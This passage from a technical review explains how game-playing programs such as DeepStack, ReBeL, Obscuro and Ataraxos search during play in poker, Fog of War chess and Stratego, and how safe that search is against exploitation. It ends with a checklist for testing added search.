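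Suppose player 1 moves first in rock-paper-scissors and the move is hidden from player 2. If player 1's search stops after that move and values it against player 2's equilibrium policy, all three moves are worth 0. The search might then return "always rock", which loses to paper.

**DeepStack**, from Moravčík and colleagues, avoids this by making the values depend on how the players reached the position. Its neural network takes the pot, the public cards and the probability of each hand for both players as input, and estimates the value of every possible hand. In the rock-paper-scissors example, such a network would receive "rock with probability 1" and return −1, so the search would learn not to always play rock.

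DeepStack has no blueprint for the whole game. It solves again at every decision and keeps only two lists between decisions: the probability that it would hold each hand after playing as it has, and a limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with each hand. It updates them as follows:

- After its own move, it uses Bayes' rule to update its hand probabilities and takes new limits for the opponent from the solution it has just computed.
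- After new public cards, it removes impossible hands and takes the limits for those cards from the last solution.
- After the opponent's move, it changes nothing.

Because of the last rule, DeepStack never has to translate a bet. It solves from the real pot, using limits that already applied before the opponent bet. Brown and Sandholm note that this resembles their "inexpensive" method.

Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the network's errors are below ε and each solve uses T iterations, exploitability is less than

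k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But the proof requires the search to consider every legal bet. To reply within five seconds, the real program considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

Local best response, a poker exploiter that had won more than 3,000 mbb/h from several competition programs, lost more than 350 mbb/h to DeepStack. This is encouraging, although a stronger exploiter might have found a weakness. DeepStack also won 492 mbb/h over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. Against the 11 who finished all 3,000 of their hands, it won an estimated 394 mbb/h, and it beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

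A search can stop early without such a network by using **several continuations**. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at the point where the search stops. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent might choose among "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" without seeing player 1's move. The search then has to make player 1 play each move a third of the time. If the list contained only the equilibrium policy and "always paper", the search might return "always scissors", which loses to rock. Safety therefore depends on whether the list covers the replies that matter. Pluribus, the six-player poker program, used four continuations: its blueprint, and versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling and raising.

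**ReBeL**, a 2020 program from Brown, Bakhtin, Lerer and Gong, trains its value network through self-play that includes search, whereas DeepStack's network learned from randomly generated poker situations. Like DeepStack, ReBeL searches a few moves ahead and estimates the value of later play from both players' hand probabilities. Its search assumes that play so far has followed its own policy. This would normally be unsafe, so ReBeL stops the solver after a random number of iterations, which prevents the opponent from knowing exactly which policy it is using. Brown and colleagues proved that, with this step, play approaches equilibrium if the network is accurate enough and the solver runs long enough.

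**Student of Games** extends the approach to both perfect- and imperfect-information games, including chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. It alternates between solving the current tree and adding promising positions to it, rather than searching to a fixed depth. A network estimates the values at the edge of the tree, so here too the theoretical guarantee depends on the network's accuracy.

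### Why common-knowledge subgames become too large

All these methods work with the common-knowledge set, which contains every state that the players cannot jointly rule out. This includes states that the program has ruled out but the opponent might consider possible, states that the opponent might think the program considers possible, and so on.

*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) illustrates the problem with a simple game. Chance picks a whole number n from 1 to N. Player 1 learns n/2 rounded down, and player 2 learns (n + 1)/2 rounded down. If n is 4, player 1 knows that it is 4 or 5, and player 2 knows that it is 3 or 4. But if n were 5, player 2 would be unsure between 5 and 6, and if it were 6, player 1 would be unsure between 6 and 7. The same reasoning extends to all N numbers, so the common-knowledge set contains all of them, even though each player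 has narrowed n down to at most two.

In two-player hold'em, the set of possible states is manageable because all bets are public. There are 1,326 × 1,225, or about 1.6 million, ways to deal both hands, and poker-specific shortcuts bring the work closer to that of handling about a thousand states.

Fog of War chess is much harder. Players see only the squares to which their own pieces can move, and they win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) calculate in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that a player may have to consider up to a billion positions, while the common-knowledge set can contain 10^18. They give two positions that look unrelated but are linked by at least nine levels of "I think that you think". In Stratego, each player can arrange their 40 hidden pieces in more than 10^33 ways.

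### What a limited search gives up

Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 method, knowledge-limited subgame solving, shortens the chain. In its simplest form, the program searches only from the states consistent with its own observations and holds its strategy fixed to the blueprint everywhere else. In the number game, this reduces a subgame with N numbers to one with two numbers.

However, the method is not safe. Zhang and Sandholm prove this with another game. Chance gives player 1 a number from 1 to N that player 2 does not see, and then each player chooses heads or tails. Player 2 wins if the choices match.

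Suppose N is 100 and player 1's blueprint plays heads 52% of the time whatever the number. Player 2's best response is to always choose heads, which wins 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 per game. Player 1 then receives the number 37 and searches, assuming that the blueprint still applies to the other 99 numbers. The best correction is to always play tails with 37, which lowers the overall frequency of heads to 51.48% and exploitability to about 0.03.

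But the program would make the same correction with any other number. It therefore always plays tails, and player 2 can win every game by playing tails too. Exploitability rises from 0.04 to 1, although every search was correct given its assumption.

The 2021 paper gives two ways to restore safety. The program can add each solution to its blueprint but use it only in later games, so exploitability never rises. This does not help in the current game, and the program has to store all its solutions. Alternatively, it can search only some of the time, so that its corrections cannot add up. In the example, player 2 cannot tell any of the 100 numbers apart, so player 1 could safely search in at most one game in a hundred.

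Without these restrictions, the program still has a weaker guarantee that an opponent with an equilibrium strategy cannot exploit it. In the example, a player 2 who chooses heads and tails equally often wins nothing from a program that always plays tails. To win, player 2 has to favour tails, which another player could exploit. The guarantee offers little protection if the opponent knows that the program never changes its strategy.

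The problem may be rare in practice. In Zhang and Sandholm's experiments on medium-sized games, the unrestricted method reduced exploitability in every practical game, even when the program searched at every decision.

### Obscuro

Obscuro is Zhang and Sandholm's 2025 program for Fog of War chess. It relies entirely on search and has no blueprint. Before each move it does the following:

1. List all the positions that fit what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and draw a few hundred at random.
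2. Combine them with the search tree from the previous move. Remove a position if Obscuro knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro knows it is false.
3. Alternate between solving this tree and adding positions to it, until time runs out. Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess engine, evaluates the positions at the edge as if both players could see the whole board.
4. Choose at random among at most three of the best moves.

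Obscuro also optimises its own strategy in positions that it can rule out but its opponent cannot. The 2021 method would have kept the strategy fixed there. These positions matter because the opponent's best reply depends on what Obscuro would do in every position the opponent considers possible. In a 1,000-game match, the full program scored 58.0% against a version that kept those strategies fixed.

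Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program and won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that its search is not always theoretically sound, because the positions it removes could be relevant. They also suggest giving the opponent a choice of continuations, as in poker, to reduce the problems caused by fixed position values.

With the restriction in step 4, Obscuro scored 70.2% against a version that could randomise more widely. But playing more predictably can make a program easier for an informed opponent to exploit, and a match between two versions of the same program would not reveal this. Zhang and Sandholm limit the risk by allowing several moves only when Obscuro classifies its computed strategy as safe, and otherwise playing the single most likely move. Training an exploiter against each version would give a better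 estimate of how much the restriction increases exploitability.

### One more training step in Stratego

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that searches without building a subgame. Ataraxos trains by self-play with regularised policy gradients. During play, its search amounts to one more training update, applied only to the current move.

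A second network, trained on self-play games, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos draws many guesses, tries each candidate move, and lets its policy network play both sides for 40 moves. It then averages the network's estimates of the final positions. Finally, it performs one step of magnetic mirror descent, which keeps the new policy close to the original network's.

The search assumes that the opponent has played and will keep playing like Ataraxos itself. Staying close to the original policy limits the damage if this assumption is wrong, as the results below show. Elo is measured against a fixed reference opponent.

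| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Full search, but with random guesses about hidden pieces | 2148 |
| Full search, but without the pull towards the original network | 1733 |

Without that pull, the program was far weaker with search than with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search overfits to quirks of the policy network that other opponents do not share. Unsafe solving failed in Coin Toss in much the same way.

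In a 20-game series, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. He knew the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. In a variant with eight pieces per side, the network alone scored 55% against him over 50 games, and the version with search then scored 67%. By then he had experience against the network, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of search.

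The theory behind the one-step update bounds how much exploitability can rise, based on the step size, but does not rule out a rise. Sokota and colleagues also note that taking only one step limits how much the program can gain from extra computing time.

### Longer searches in 2026

Kubíček and colleagues study training during play and allow many updates instead of one. They compared their methods with the one-step update that Ataraxos uses. In small games with highly exploitable blueprints, every method reduced exploitability, and Resolve reduced it most.

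In larger games they could only compare match results. They gave the opponent, a policy without search, the same extra time to train. They also took the two players from different training runs, so that search could not profit from knowing the opponent's exact policy. All the longer searches did better than the one-step update. In Battleship, the longer searches won more than 80% of games, while the one-step update gained little.

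Unsafe solving often won more than Resolve in these matches, although Resolve had done better where Kubíček and colleagues could measure exploitability. Extra search time seemed to make knowledge-limited search worse but improved methods that used the whole common-knowledge set, so its effect is worth testing.

The next table compares the systems by how far they search and what they rely on for safety.

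| System | What it searches | What replaces the rest of the game | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | The last two betting rounds | Nothing, since it solves to the end | Measured in smaller poker games; not guaranteed after off-tree bets |
| DeepStack | The current betting round | A network that values every hand | Proved if the search includes all bets; otherwise tested with one exploiter |
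| Depth-limited solving | A few moves | The opponent's choice of several continuations | Depends on the list of continuations |
| ReBeL | A few moves | A network trained through self-play with search | Proved if the network is accurate |
| Student of Games | A tree that grows during the search | A network that values every hidden state | Proved if the network is accurate |
| Obscuro | A sample of the possible positions | An ordinary chess engine's evaluation | Assumed |
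| Ataraxos | The current move only | Simulated play and a value network | Possible harm limited by the step size; exploitability not measured |
| Kubíček and colleagues (Resolve) | The whole subgame, by sampling | Nothing, since it plays to the end | Proved if training converges; measured in small games |

### A checklist for adding search

Search can make a good policy worse, so a designer should test the complete program and compare it with the policy alone.

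1. **Measure exploitability with search switched on.** In a small version of the game, run the search at every decision, combine the results into one policy and compute its exact exploitability. Each search should start from the strategy that earlier searches would have produced, as it would in real play.
2. **Measure the blueprint in the same way.** Try weak, average and strong blueprints, because a search that repairs a weak one may damage a strong one.
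3. **Train exploiters against both versions of the full program.** Give them the same budget. In Rubin's card game, exploiters revealed a difference that the head-to-head result had hidden.
4. **Let the exploiters make off-tree moves.** An exploiter limited to the bets in the search will miss the weaknesses that nested solving is meant to fix.
5. **Play matches with equal computing time and different training seeds.** Otherwise search may appear to help only because it has more time or knows its opponent's policy.
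6. **Vary the search time and the pull towards the blueprint.** Include a setting with no search. If results get worse as the search becomes longer or freer, it is probably overfitting to its assumptions about the opponent.
7. **Test the guesses about hidden information.** Use opponents that play very differently from the self-play policy, since a belief network trained on self-play may misread their moves.
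8. **Discard temporary changes after each game.** Kubíček and colleagues found in early experiments that if they kept the updated network, changes meant for one subgame made play worse in others.
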